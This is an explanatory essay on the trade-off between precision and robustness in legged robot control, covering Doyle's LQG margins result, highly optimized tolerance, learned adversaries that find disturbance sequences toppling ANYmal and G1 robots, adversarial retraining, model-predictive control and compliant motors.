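In the 1960s and 1970s, control engineers learned to compute the best controller for a given model instead of adjusting one by hand. The standard method, LQG, minimizes the average of squared errors plus squared control effort, given random disturbances and sensor noise of known size. It produces a state estimator and gains that turn the estimate into commands.

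If the controller can measure every part of the state directly, the optimal gains are guaranteed to tolerate motors from half to twice as strong as modelled, or an extra phase lag of up to 60 degrees. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee exists when the controller has to use estimates of the state, as a legged robot's does.

He proved it with a small example, an unstable system with two state variables. LQG yields one gain for the estimator and one for the controller, and both grow as the engineer puts more weight on accuracy or expects larger disturbances. If the motor is stronger than modelled by a fraction e, the loop is unstable whenever e times the product of the two gains exceeds 1. With the accuracy weight and the expected disturbance level both set to 1, the product is about 18, so a motor 6 percent too strong makes the loop unstable.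 With both set to 10,000, the product is about 10,400, and an error of 0.01 percent is enough.

The estimator uses a copy of the model to predict the effect of each command. If the motor is slightly too strong, the body moves further than predicted, and the difference enters the estimate as if an outside disturbance had caused it. The controller then responds to a disturbance that doesn't exist, which produces another wrong prediction. High gains make each error larger than the last. The optimization can't prevent this because its score includes the effects of noise and disturbances but not of errors in the model.

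Doyle's example shows only that the LQG method doesn't guarantee a stability margin. Many LQG controllers have comfortable margins, and Doyle advised testing each design. He also suggested designing the estimator for extra, fictitious noise, which makes it less accurate when the model is correct but may make it more tolerant of errors in the model. Domain randomization similarly adds variation to the simulation that the designers don't expect to meet in exactly that form. Doyle's result doesn't cover trained policies, but a policy can also score well in training and still tolerate little modeling error if the simulation never varies the property it gets wrong.

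### Highly optimized tolerance

Two decades later, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson argued much more broadly, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, that a system tuned for high performance against expected disturbances becomes unusually sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in its own design.

Their example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each square holds a tree or is empty. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely and arranges the empty squares as firebreaks, to leave as many trees as possible standing on average. The best layouts have many small patches of trees where sparks are common and a few large ones where sparks are rare. More than 90 percent of the grid still holds trees after a fire, far more than in a forest planted at random.

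Such a forest has two weaknesses that a random one lacks. One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire into the next patch, and a change in where the sparks land starts fires in the large patches. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derives the best patch sizes exactly. By its formula, if sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one half of a forest than in the other, the patches in that half should be 100 times larger. If sparks then start landing evenly across the forest, the average fire becomes about 46 times as large.

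For a robot, the disturbances are pushes, slips and sensor errors. A designer who expects pushes mostly from behind might choose a stance and a stepping rule that handle those well but leave the robot vulnerable to pushes from the side. The robot would handle the expected pushes better than a general-purpose design would, but handle the others worse.

In the abstract of *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle go further and describe this mixture of robustness and fragility as an inevitable feature of complex systems, not an accident of evolution or engineering. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that parts designed to make a system robust can also make it fragile in new ways. A balancing robot's state estimator fits this description, because the robot needs it to stay upright but can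 fall if the estimate is wrong.

Newman and colleagues raised the most useful objection, which is that the designer in the forest model cares only about the average harvest and so accepts a small chance of losing almost everything. When they made the designer averse to large losses and repeated the calculation on a 128 by 128 grid, total losses disappeared, while the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion. Much of the fragility therefore came from the choice of goal. They expected the cautious design to cope better with misplaced trees and shifted sparks too, but they didn't test this, and they warn that caution could reduce the yield more in other models. Carlson and Doyle had themselves noted that engineers commonly accept less than peak performance to gain robustness.

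The evidence from real systems is thin. Carlson and Doyle say their model forest isn't meant to represent a real one, and Newman and colleagues note that the sizes of real forest fires follow a different pattern from the one the model predicts. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) questions the assumption of a single designer and studies forests with many self-interested owners, but this matters less for a robot that one company designs. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, tested the theory on three computer models of cell division and linked the fragile parts they found to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. But almost any complicated system is more sensitive to some changes than to others, so a test would have to compare versions of the same system tuned to different degrees to show that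 optimization caused the difference.

Highly optimized tolerance is therefore a plausible warning about tuning, but it doesn't set a fixed limit as Bode's integral does. An engineer can make the forest less fragile by choosing a different goal, whereas the integral's total is 10.4 whatever the goal.

### Does precision cause fragility?

People sometimes sum up these results as "precision causes fragility", which is only partly right, as a simple controller for the example robot shows. Suppose the controller places the zero moment point K times as far from the middle of the feet as the capture point is. The gain K must be more than 1, or the robot falls.

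| Gain K | Lean under a steady 10-newton push | Largest steady push | Delay that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 cm | 27 newtons | 0.18 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 cm | 44 newtons | 0.08 seconds |
| 10 | 0.2 cm | 49 newtons | 0.04 seconds |

The first two results assume no delay. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 makes the robot nine times as precise under a steady push and lets it withstand a push nearly twice as strong. The largest brief push it can withstand stays at 16.5 newton-seconds in all three cases, because the length of the feet sets that limit. The more precise robot is therefore at least as robust against pushes.

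High gain makes the robot sensitive to delay. At a gain of 10, a lag of 0.05 seconds between a movement and its correction makes the robot sway harder and harder until it falls, even if nobody touches it. The same lag is harmless at a gain of 2. Bolt's policy updates 50 times a second, so waiting for the next update would add up to 0.02 seconds of lag.

Flexing has a similar effect. A leg or trunk that bends delays the correction, and near its natural frequency it also enlarges the movement. A high-gain loop that still acts strongly at that frequency can strengthen the vibration. The X-59, NASA's newer supersonic aircraft, is about half as unstable as the X-29, but Grauer finds it not much easier to control because its structure starts to flex at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's frequency.

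Joints that hold their position stiffly have trouble with hard contact. Suppose the controller resists deviations from the planned foot height with 20,000 newtons per metre, and the foot lands on an unseen bump 1 centimetre high. The foot presses on the bump with an extra 200 newtons, about 40 percent of the example robot's weight. At a tenth of the stiffness, the extra force is only 20 newtons, but the foot also sags further from its planned height whenever it carries a load.

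High gain also makes the robot follow its sensors more closely. Lecture notes from LTH (2019), the engineering faculty of Lund University, give the rule S + T = 1, where T measures how strongly the robot follows both its commands and the errors in its sensors. When S is close to zero, T is close to 1, and the robot reproduces a sensor error almost in full. If its tilt sensor is off by one degree, a very precise controller holds the body one degree from upright, which moves the example robot's centre of mass by 1.6 centimetres.

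The slogan also doesn't cover precision that comes from sources other than feedback. In a rehearsed dance, the controller can calculate the torques for each movement in advance and send them before any error occurs. These commands don't depend on feedback, so they leave S unchanged. Two robots that dance equally well can therefore have very different margins.

Raising the gain on fixed hardware makes a robot more precise but less tolerant of delay, flexing and hard contact. Faster motors and sensors can improve precision and robustness together, as the table of lowest peaks shows.

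### Which robots the theorems cover

Bode's integral applies best to a robot that balances on two wheels, because the robot stays in contact with the ground and behaves much like the pendulum. It also applies to a biped standing on flat feet, as long as the biped sways only slightly. It limits a trained policy in the same way as a hand-designed controller, provided the policy responds smoothly to small errors. Training can find a better compromise within this limit, but it can't lower the integral.

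For a robot arm bolted to the floor or a patrol robot on four wheels, the total is usually zero. Their feedback loops still amplify some disturbances, but without the extra amplification that instability causes.

The theory stops applying to a standing robot under large pushes, because its motors and feet have limits. Stein points out that no controller with limited force can stabilize an unstable system from every starting state. In his simulations of the X-29, the aircraft settled after small commands, but a command only slightly larger than one it could handle sent it out of control once the control surfaces reached their top speed. A similar limit contributed to the crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter prototype in 1989, and to a second Gripen crash in 1993 after engineers had redesigned the control program. Stein approximates a speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth during large movements.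 If a hard push cut the example robot's usable range from 20 to 10 radians per second, its lowest peak would rise from 1.7 to 2.8 while it was recovering.

This analysis is even harder to apply to walking, because S is defined for one fixed set of equations and a walking robot's equations change every time a foot lands, lifts or slips. Bolt has point feet and must keep stepping to stay upright, so the bound for a standing robot is of little use for it. Engineers can still measure a margin directly by adding delay to the loop a few milliseconds at a time until the robot falls, but the result holds only for that gait, speed and floor.

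## Experiments that search for the smallest disturbance that topples a walking robot

The formulas for a standing robot don't carry over to a walking one, so engineers disturb a walking robot and see whether it falls, often in only a few trials. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), testers kicked a four-legged robot three times, and it stumbled but stayed up each time. The paper concludes that the robot's policy is robust against collisions and slipping feet. But a robot that falls after half of all such kicks would still survive three in a row one time in eight.

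Kicking the robot more times would give a better estimate of how often it falls after a typical kick, but could still miss a rare sequence of weak disturbances that makes it fall every time. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network, a *learned adversary*, to find such sequences. They worked at ETH Zurich with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg.

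### How the search works

The robot's policy stays fixed during the search. At each time step, the adversary receives readings of the robot's state and outputs a disturbance. Because it keeps receiving new readings, it can build up a stumble over several steps, whereas a standard push test applies pushes regardless of what the robot is doing.

Shi and colleagues restricted the adversary to disturbances that robots meet in the field. It could change the speed commands, add an error to the orientation that the state estimator reports, and apply forces that the policy had no sensor for. They left the joint sensors alone because errors in modern ones are negligible. These were the limits in their main experiment:

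| What the adversary changes | Largest change | Real disturbance it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed command | 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and 29 degrees per second of turning | Odd commands from an operator or a navigation program |
| Estimated orientation | 3 degrees in forward tilt, sideways tilt and heading | State estimator error |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis | Stumbling and slipping |

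A force of 15 newtons is about 3 percent of the robot's weight. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so a tilt error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its limit of 3 degrees.

Training adjusted the adversary to raise this score:

score = sum over time steps t of γᵗ × (bonusₜ − aliveₜ), minus λ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × …

aliveₜ is 1 while the robot hasn't failed, so the adversary loses a point for every time step the robot stays up. The factor γ gives later time steps less weight. The bonus goes up when the body tilts, when it shakes and when the motors exceed their torque limits. Early in training the robot rarely falls, and the bonus indicates which disturbances bring it closer to falling.

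The last term keeps the disturbances smooth. Without it, the adversary jumped between its largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors don't often do. ‖W₁‖, ‖W₂‖ and so on measure the size of the weights in each layer of the network. Their product limits how sharply the output can change when the readings change slightly, and λ sets how much the term counts.

Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler option, rewarding the adversary for lowering the policy's own training score, but the robot didn't fall. The policy lost more points by walking badly than by falling, so the adversary learned to spoil the robot's walking while keeping it on its feet. With the adversary's score described above, training settled on a successful attack after 240 rounds. It took 650 rounds without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the bonus for excessive torque.

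### Random pushes, volunteers and the adversary

The first experiment simulated a robot controlled by a simple policy that had no information about the ground ahead. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The adversary could push the robot's body forward or backward with up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of the robot's weight, and sideways with up to another 100 newtons.

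For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests with the same limits:

- a constant push, chosen at random
- random pushes at a rate of one every two seconds
- pushes at full strength in random directions, also one every two seconds
- a random knock lasting 0.2 seconds

The disturbances in these four tests are substantial. A 100-newton knock lasting 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 50 kg body by 0.4 metres per second, as much as the robot's walking speed. None of the tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made it fall every time.

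With no falls in 1,000 trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such pushes would topple the robot. The push tests were therefore accurate for random pushes, but they did not reveal the worst case. The adversary could not only aim its pushes but also change them at every time step, which gave it a second advantage. A fifth test, using random pushes that changed equally fast, would have better isolated the effect of aim.

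Shi and colleagues then tested whether people could find the weakness by hand. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the same simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push it with up to 100 newtons and to change its sideways and turning speeds. Each volunteer had five minutes after learning the controls, and three of the 100 succeeded. On average, those three took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to make the robot fall. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained an adversary that received no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second. It took 1.38 seconds on average and made the robot roll over faster.

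The result shows that an engineer who spends a few minutes pushing a robot around will probably miss such weaknesses, even in a policy trained without random pushes. People might still find them with practice, since the adversary itself had many rounds of training.

### A competition-winning policy on flat ground

The second experiment used a much more capable policy by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The policy receives 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground and has a memory of earlier readings. Shi and colleagues describe its real-world failures as rare.

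Researchers can't apply precisely controlled forces to a real walking robot, so the adversary changed only the speed commands and the estimated orientation. In simulation, it made the robot fall on flat ground with orientation errors of no more than 3 degrees. The researchers then ran the same test on a real ANYmal, which lost its balance in a similar way. They stopped the run just before the robot hit the ground to avoid damage. The paper shows the robot's joint movements during this run but gives no failure rate over repeated runs, so it provides good evidence that the weakness exists outside simulation but doesn't establish how reliably the attack works there.

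When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in reality. This puts the threshold for toppling it between 2 and 3 degrees, but only for an attack trained at the larger size. An adversary trained from the start with errors of at most 2 degrees might have found a different sequence that toppled the robot. Finding such a sequence proves that the robot can't withstand every disturbance of that size, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can.

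To check whether 3 degrees was realistic, the researchers compared the state estimator's output with measurements from a motion-capture system, which tracks a robot with external cameras. The estimator's error peaked at almost 3 degrees while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. Such errors tend to be considerably larger on uneven or slippery ground, or after a push.

Within the limits in the table, adversaries that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only forces on the feet all failed to topple the robot. Adversaries that could use any two of these, or all three, succeeded. A robot can therefore pass tests of each disturbance separately and still fall when they are combined.

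Terrain can be part of the combination that topples a robot. In simulated trials near stairs, the adversary steered the robot to the edge and turned it before making it fall. On flat ground, it made the robot fall without turning it first.

Hand-designed controllers can have the same weakness as trained policies. Using the same method, with the same limits on commands and orientation errors, Shi and colleagues toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, running a hand-designed controller. They tested only one such controller, so their study can't show which type is more vulnerable.

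### Retraining the policy against the adversary

The disturbances an adversary finds can also serve as training examples. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition policy in simulation, with a 5 percent chance that the adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks in training can make a robot overcautious.

They then trained a new adversary against the retrained policy, and it failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the real robot, an operator added further disturbances by hand without causing a fall. The retrained policy also coped better with hazards unrelated to the adversary, recovering on a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

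The retraining hardly affected how precisely the robot followed speed commands:

| Terrain | Change in average speed error | Change in average joint torque |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.002 metres per second | +0.42 newton-metres |
| Rough | −0.006 | −1.76 |
| Stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Random stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |

This doesn't contradict the trade-off in feedback theory, because the original policy may not have been the best compromise available. Average speed error is also only one measure of precision, and any loss may have been in something the researchers didn't measure.

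Other teams have reported similar results. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that a humanoid trained with disturbances to its joint torques followed commands under normal conditions about as accurately as robots trained by other methods. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, measured the largest impulse from which a humanoid recovers 80 percent of the time. Their training method raised this impulse by 16.7 percent over the best alternative they tested and reduced the error in following speed commands by 35.4 percent.

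The failed second attack is limited evidence of safety. Shi and colleagues point out that each search tends to settle on one way of toppling the robot, although there may be others, and that their method can't guarantee finding every weakness. They retrained the simple policy against an adversary that could push from only one side. A new adversary that could push from both sides toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing from the side that the first adversary couldn't use.

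They also didn't compare the retrained competition policy with one given the same extra training on random disturbances alone. *OneSteer* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a different problem, a humanoid that fails to reproduce some recorded human movements. Retraining on 329 recordings that a search had picked out as likely failures fixed 48 percent of the failures, compared with 27 percent for 329 recordings picked at random from the whole library. Running the original policy again without retraining "fixed" 12 percent by chance. The search helped, but more than half of the improvement would have happened without it.

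### What random training disturbances miss

Many engineers rely on domain randomization to make a policy robust, so Shi and colleagues tested it. They trained a simulated robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained an adversary with the same force limit, which still made the robot fall. They lowered the limit step by step until the robot could withstand the adversary, and did the same for a robot trained without random pushes. Domain randomization increased the force the robot could withstand, and retraining against the adversary increased it further, especially on uneven ground.

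This is probably because toppling the robot takes pushes in the right direction at many successive moments, and random pushes almost never line up that way. A policy can therefore train for a very long time against random pushes of up to 100 newtons without encountering the few sequences that would topple the robot.

In a second test, the researchers trained a robot using only random pushes within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. This range was too narrow, and pushes from the side easily toppled the robot. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. After another round of retraining, it resisted pushes in both directions.

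This resembles what highly optimized tolerance predicts, but the robot may never have learned to resist sideways pushes. The experiment doesn't show that training on forward and backward pushes made it worse at handling sideways ones.

### Later studies

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the Unitree G1. Their adversary distorts the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground and the commands to its motors. It also controls when it acts and is penalized each time, so it learns to save its disturbances for moments when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, it did not disturb the robot on flat ground, then made it fall with a few disturbances as it was about to climb a flight of stairs.

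In simulation, a G1 trained with domain randomization completed its task 94.4 percent of the time under random disturbances, but never when the adversary chose disturbances within the same limits. After training against the adversary, it completed the task 97.4 percent of the time under random disturbances and 95.7 percent of the time under the adversary's.

They then compared the two training methods on a real G1, with 20 attempts on each kind of ground and no adversary:

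| Ground | Trained with domain randomization | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 | 17 |
| Gravel | 14 | 18 |
| Sand | 14 | 18 |
| Grass | 16 | 19 |
| All | 64 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The difference on grass could easily be chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. The robots also tried a 48-second dance. The one trained with domain randomization drifted further and further from the planned movements and lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the other finished.

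This study also found the loss of performance that Shi and colleagues had tried to avoid. When the adversary disturbed the robot constantly during training, the robot performed worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with domain randomization. The loss was smaller when the adversary chose when to act. But if the penalty for acting was so high that the adversary hardly ever acted, the robot gained little robustness. Whether a robot loses precision as it becomes more robust therefore depends partly on how engineers train it.

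Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, added errors to the sensor readings of simulated four-legged robots. They ran an ANYmal for up to four seconds at a time, ten times on each of three kinds of terrain. It never fell when undisturbed, fell once in 30 runs with random errors, and fell ten times with errors of the same maximum size chosen by their adversarial method. Two older methods of choosing the errors caused eight falls each, so it's uncertain whether the new method is better. After retraining, the errors lowered the robot's score less, but the paper doesn't report how often the retrained robot fell.

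The same team's *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a smaller sensor error on an ANYmal and another four-legged robot, the Aliengo. Random errors slowed the Aliengo by 0.6 percent, while errors chosen by the adversary slowed it by 13.5 percent and the ANYmal by 24.4 percent. The paper also reports fall rates per control step of 0.46 percent for the undisturbed Aliengo and 1.42 percent for the Aliengo under attack. Taken literally, the first figure would mean that the undisturbed robot fell in more than four out of five runs, which is hard to reconcile with its almost constant speed.

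Both studies confirm that well-chosen errors do far more harm than random errors of the same size. They are less informative about real robots than the ETH Zurich study because neither bases the size of its errors on those of a real sensor. Their adversaries also use the internal weights of the robot's policy, while the ETH Zurich adversary only has to observe the robot. Both studies reward the adversary for lowering the policy's own score, an approach that failed in the ETH Zurich study. It probably worked for these policies because their scores depended mainly on forward speed, which a robot loses when it falls.

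Training against an adversary sometimes helps less than other changes to training. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under a constant force stayed up for 4.8 seconds on average. Modelling the closed linkages in its legs during training raised this to 8.5 seconds, and adding an adversary raised it to 9.7.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the real-robot attack on another legged robot. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) includes a test on a physical mobile robot, but it concerns violations of safety rules, not balance. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) still relies on the 2024 study for quantitative evidence. It also says that study showed robots are more vulnerable at certain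 points in their stride, although none of its experiments tested this.

A fuller test on hardware would need a way to apply known forces to a walking robot. *ADAPT* (2026) used a partial substitute, adding known torques to the shoulder, elbow and waist joints of a real G1 as it walked at 0.8 metres per second. This was done to check whether software could estimate the disturbance, not to make the robot fall, but an adversary could apply torques in the same way.

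### Nature is not an adversary

The main objection to these experiments is that natural disturbances are mostly unrelated to the robot's weaknesses. A wet floor, for example, is slippery whether or not the robot is at its least stable. A sequence of disturbances that only a trained network can find may therefore never occur in use. The rarity of real failures with the competition policy supports this objection, as do the 1,000 push trials without a fall.

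Shi and colleagues reply that robots already encounter disturbances this large. Their robot's state estimator was off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and an operator can easily command a speed of half a metre per second. They conclude that the risk of such a failure in operation is "non-negligible". This answers the objection that the disturbances are unrealistically large, but not that they are unrealistically well coordinated. An estimator that is briefly off by 3 degrees isn't necessarily off in the direction and at the time that would make the robot fall.

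Suppose a robot falls only when three disturbances all push in particular directions during seven successive intervals of 0.2 seconds, and each disturbance has a 50% chance of doing so in each interval. The chance of this sequence is 1 in 2²¹, or about 1 in 2.1 million. An hour of walking contains 18,000 intervals, so the robot would fall roughly once every 120 hours. A test of 1,000 pushes would almost certainly miss the problem, but a company with 100 robots would see a fall almost every hour they all walked.

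The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the chance of a fall, because real disturbances don't behave like coin tosses. Most are well below their maximum size, which makes a fall less likely. But they also tend to arrive together, in the kind of combination that toppled the robot when single disturbances couldn't. When a foot slips, for example, the body lurches, the state estimator's error grows and the operator may send a sudden correction.

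Training against adversaries also helped the G1 humanoid climb stairs and cross gravel on real ground, where it succeeded in 90 attempts out of 100 instead of 64. This is better evidence against the objection that adversaries find only artificial weaknesses. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different method. It estimates the worst-case performance of trained policies in simulation and reports that these estimates help predict how well the policies perform on a real G1.

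The objection is also weaker for a robot in a crowd, where someone who sees it stagger may push it again. In the volunteer experiment, 97 of 100 roboticists failed to topple a robot this way with weak pushes, which suggests that most people would fail too. But a patrol robot may meet far more than 100 people in a day, and they can push harder than 100 newtons.

To find out how often ordinary disturbances occur in sequences like the adversary's, engineers would have to record commands, estimator errors and contact forces over months of normal use, then replay the recordings in simulation and count the falls. Shi and colleagues compared the adversary's output with a recording of estimator errors from one indoor walk, which is enough to judge the size of the errors but not how often a dangerous sequence occurs.

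## Trials of methods that let robots withstand more

After retraining, ANYmal withstood tilt errors of 5 degrees, whereas errors of 3 degrees had toppled it before. Engineers can also widen the range of conditions a robot can handle by programming it to plan a new response to every push, building legs that give way on impact, varying its training conditions, or letting it estimate, as it walks, what has changed. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but seldom by pushing a real robot with a known force.

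### Re-planning many times a second

The standard hand-designed response to a push is *model-predictive control*. In each cycle, the controller takes the latest estimate of the robot's state and uses a simplified model to predict how the body would move under various foot forces and footsteps. It then searches for the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of cost(xₖ, uₖ) over the time steps k of the plan, where xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt × f(xₖ, uₖ)

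Here xₖ is the predicted state at time step k, uₖ is the set of foot forces and foot movements, f is the model and Δt is the length of a time step. The cost function increases when the robot strays from its intended motion or uses a lot of force. The plan must also stay within limits on friction and on the position of the zero moment point.

The controller carries out only the first part of the plan, then measures the robot's state and plans again. A push shows up as an unexpected position and speed in the next cycle, so nobody has to foresee it.

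In Li and colleagues' simulation of a G1 with this kind of controller, the robot recovered from forward pushes of up to 245 newtons and backward pushes of up to 205. Under the hardest forward push, the vertical force on the stepping leg briefly reached about 2,000 newtons, nearly six times the weight of a 35 kg G1, and a real leg would have to survive that. Li and colleagues didn't run the same controller with slower re-planning or fixed footsteps, so their results don't show how much of the robot's ability to recover comes from re-planning.

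Ghansah, Esteban and Ames (2025), in *Hierarchical Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control for Robust Locomotion on Humanoid Robots*, isolated the effect of step timing. Their planner uses a version of the pendulum model to choose the length and duration of the next steps 40 times a second, and another layer calculates the forces 500 times a second. They pushed a simulated G1 with up to 600 newtons forwards or backwards, combined with up to 400 newtons sideways, for 0.1 seconds as it stepped in place. They repeated each combination five times, at different moments in the step.

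When the planner could vary the step duration between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, the robot recovered from 36 percent more of the pushes than when every step took 0.35 seconds. The adaptive robot took slower steps on average, so its advantage came from changing the timing when it needed to. This fits the pendulum calculation, in which a 0.3-second step could absorb a push 23 percent larger than a 0.4-second step could.

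The 36 percent depends on which pushes the researchers chose. A push of 600 newtons for 0.1 seconds changes the speed of a 35 kg body by 1.7 metres per second, and probably neither version could withstand that. Both versions withstand very weak pushes. Adding more pushes that are this strong or very weak would shrink the difference between the versions, even with the same robot.

Ghansah and colleagues also pushed a real G1, which responded by taking longer and faster steps, but they don't report how hard they pushed. The robot carried an extra computer, a power bank and a tracking camera to run the controller.

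Arms can help when there is a wall within reach. In *Bracing for Impact*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) simulated a humanoid that put out a hand to brace itself. While walking at up to half a metre per second, it recovered from pushes of up to 100 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) describes trials on a real humanoid. The testers alternated pushes between a baseline planner and an optimized one, and the average recovery time was 57 percent shorter with the latter. They couldn't measure the pushes directly, so they compared how fast the capture point error grew at impact. That rate differed between the two planners by less than 5 percent on average.

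In another comparison, the robot regained high stability 316 milliseconds after a push when it used its hand and 384 milliseconds after when it used only its legs. But it used only its legs when a push didn't trigger the hand, and some of those pushes may have been milder.

The main weakness of model-predictive control is its dependence on the model. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, explain that small errors in the assumed terrain, friction or motor behaviour can build up between plans and destabilize the robot. In their simulation of the 25 kg MIT Humanoid, the model-predictive controller quickly failed on uneven ground because the feet landed earlier or later than planned. It also failed when commanded to walk at 2.25 metres per second while turning sharply, because parts of the robot's body collided.

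Jeon and colleagues then trained a neural network to correct the joint torques 100 times a second. With these corrections, the robot crossed the uneven ground and followed the fast command. The corrections mostly opposed the planned torques, particularly just before a foot was due to land, and relied heavily on the ankle. The researchers suggest this ankle use may help explain why trained policies cope well when feet gain or lose contact with the ground. Training required solving the planning problem for thousands of simulated robots at once.

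Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, used a network to adjust the goals of a hand-designed controller instead of its torques. Their simulated four-legged robot survived 77 percent of the disturbances in a grid with the network and 50 percent without it. Adjusting where the feet landed contributed most to this gain. The percentages depend on the choice of grid.

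A more detailed model is another remedy, although it takes longer to compute. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) ran a whole-body model in real time on physical four-legged robots and a full-sized humanoid. This shows that current computers are fast enough, but it doesn't measure how much more the robots can withstand.

### Motors that give way

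Even a controller that plans every 10 milliseconds is too slow for the start of a collision, when the force can peak within a few milliseconds. The leg itself has to absorb that force through *compliance*, which means giving way, as a spring does, instead of holding a position rigidly.

Software can make a stiff arm behave compliantly through *impedance control*. The controller calculates the force of an imaginary spring and shock absorber between the robot's hand and its planned position, and the motors produce that force:

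force = K × (planned position − actual position) + D × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the strength of the shock absorber. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, explained the method to Quanta Magazine using the example of a robot arm that draws on a whiteboard without crushing the marker's tip. The engineer makes the spring soft in the direction perpendicular to the board and stiffer along the board's surface.

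Suppose the board is 1 centimetre closer than in the robot's model. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre in every direction, the marker presses on the board with 20 newtons. Lowering the stiffness to 100 newtons per metre in the direction into the board, where the model may be wrong, reduces this to 1 newton. Along the surface, where the task needs precision, the stiffness is still 2,000, so a newton of friction moves the tip only half a millimetre off its line.

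Roboticists have known how to do this for more than 40 years, but Kuindersma says the classical methods require a lot of knowledge about the robot, its surroundings and the task. An engineer can choose the soft direction for a whiteboard in advance, but not for every object in a kitchen.

The motors also have to yield when something pushes on the leg. A conventional robot joint uses a fast motor and a gearbox with a high ratio. At a ratio of 100 to 1, anything that pushes on the leg has to overcome 10,000 times the motor's rotational inertia, compared with 36 times at 6 to 1, plus the friction of the gears. For his Cheetah robots, Sangbae Kim of MIT pioneered motors that yield to unexpected impacts without damage. These motors also convert electric current into force with relatively little error, so the controller can estimate the force on a leg from the current, without a force sensor.

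Kim told Quanta Magazine that these motors made reinforcement learning practical for legged robots, because robots with conventional motors broke whenever a policy made a mistake. This is plausible, but Kim is describing his own invention. Faster chips and better training methods arrived in the same decade, and nobody in the article cites a trial that separates their effects from those of the motors.

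### The dispute over position-only control

*Vision-language-action models* are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that these models basically learn to move between defined poses. Their training data come from video and human demonstrations, which lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn to control force, according to Kuindersma.

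Pulkit Agrawal of MIT argues that robots are still heavy and stiff compared with people, so a small position error produces a large force, which breaks delicate objects. A robot can avoid the problem by moving slowly, just as a careful driver could push a chair into place with a car. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why Atlas moves slowly when it grasps car parts but gracefully when it touches only the floor.

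Parada said her team was surprised by how far they could push position-based models without any other sensing, but she thought even an internet-sized collection of such data would very likely not be enough. Kuindersma thought it an overstatement that every useful task needs force control, but said that for useful autonomous humanoids, "Force as a first-class citizen is absolutely required."

The engineers therefore mostly agree that position-only control is not enough for a general-purpose robot, but they disagree about how to fix it. Agrawal trains simulated humanoids to be compliant. Russ Tedrake of MIT favours collecting large amounts of data and training large models on it. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, called the vision-language-action design "just all wrong" and wants to replace current models with ones that can learn force and acceleration at a basic level.

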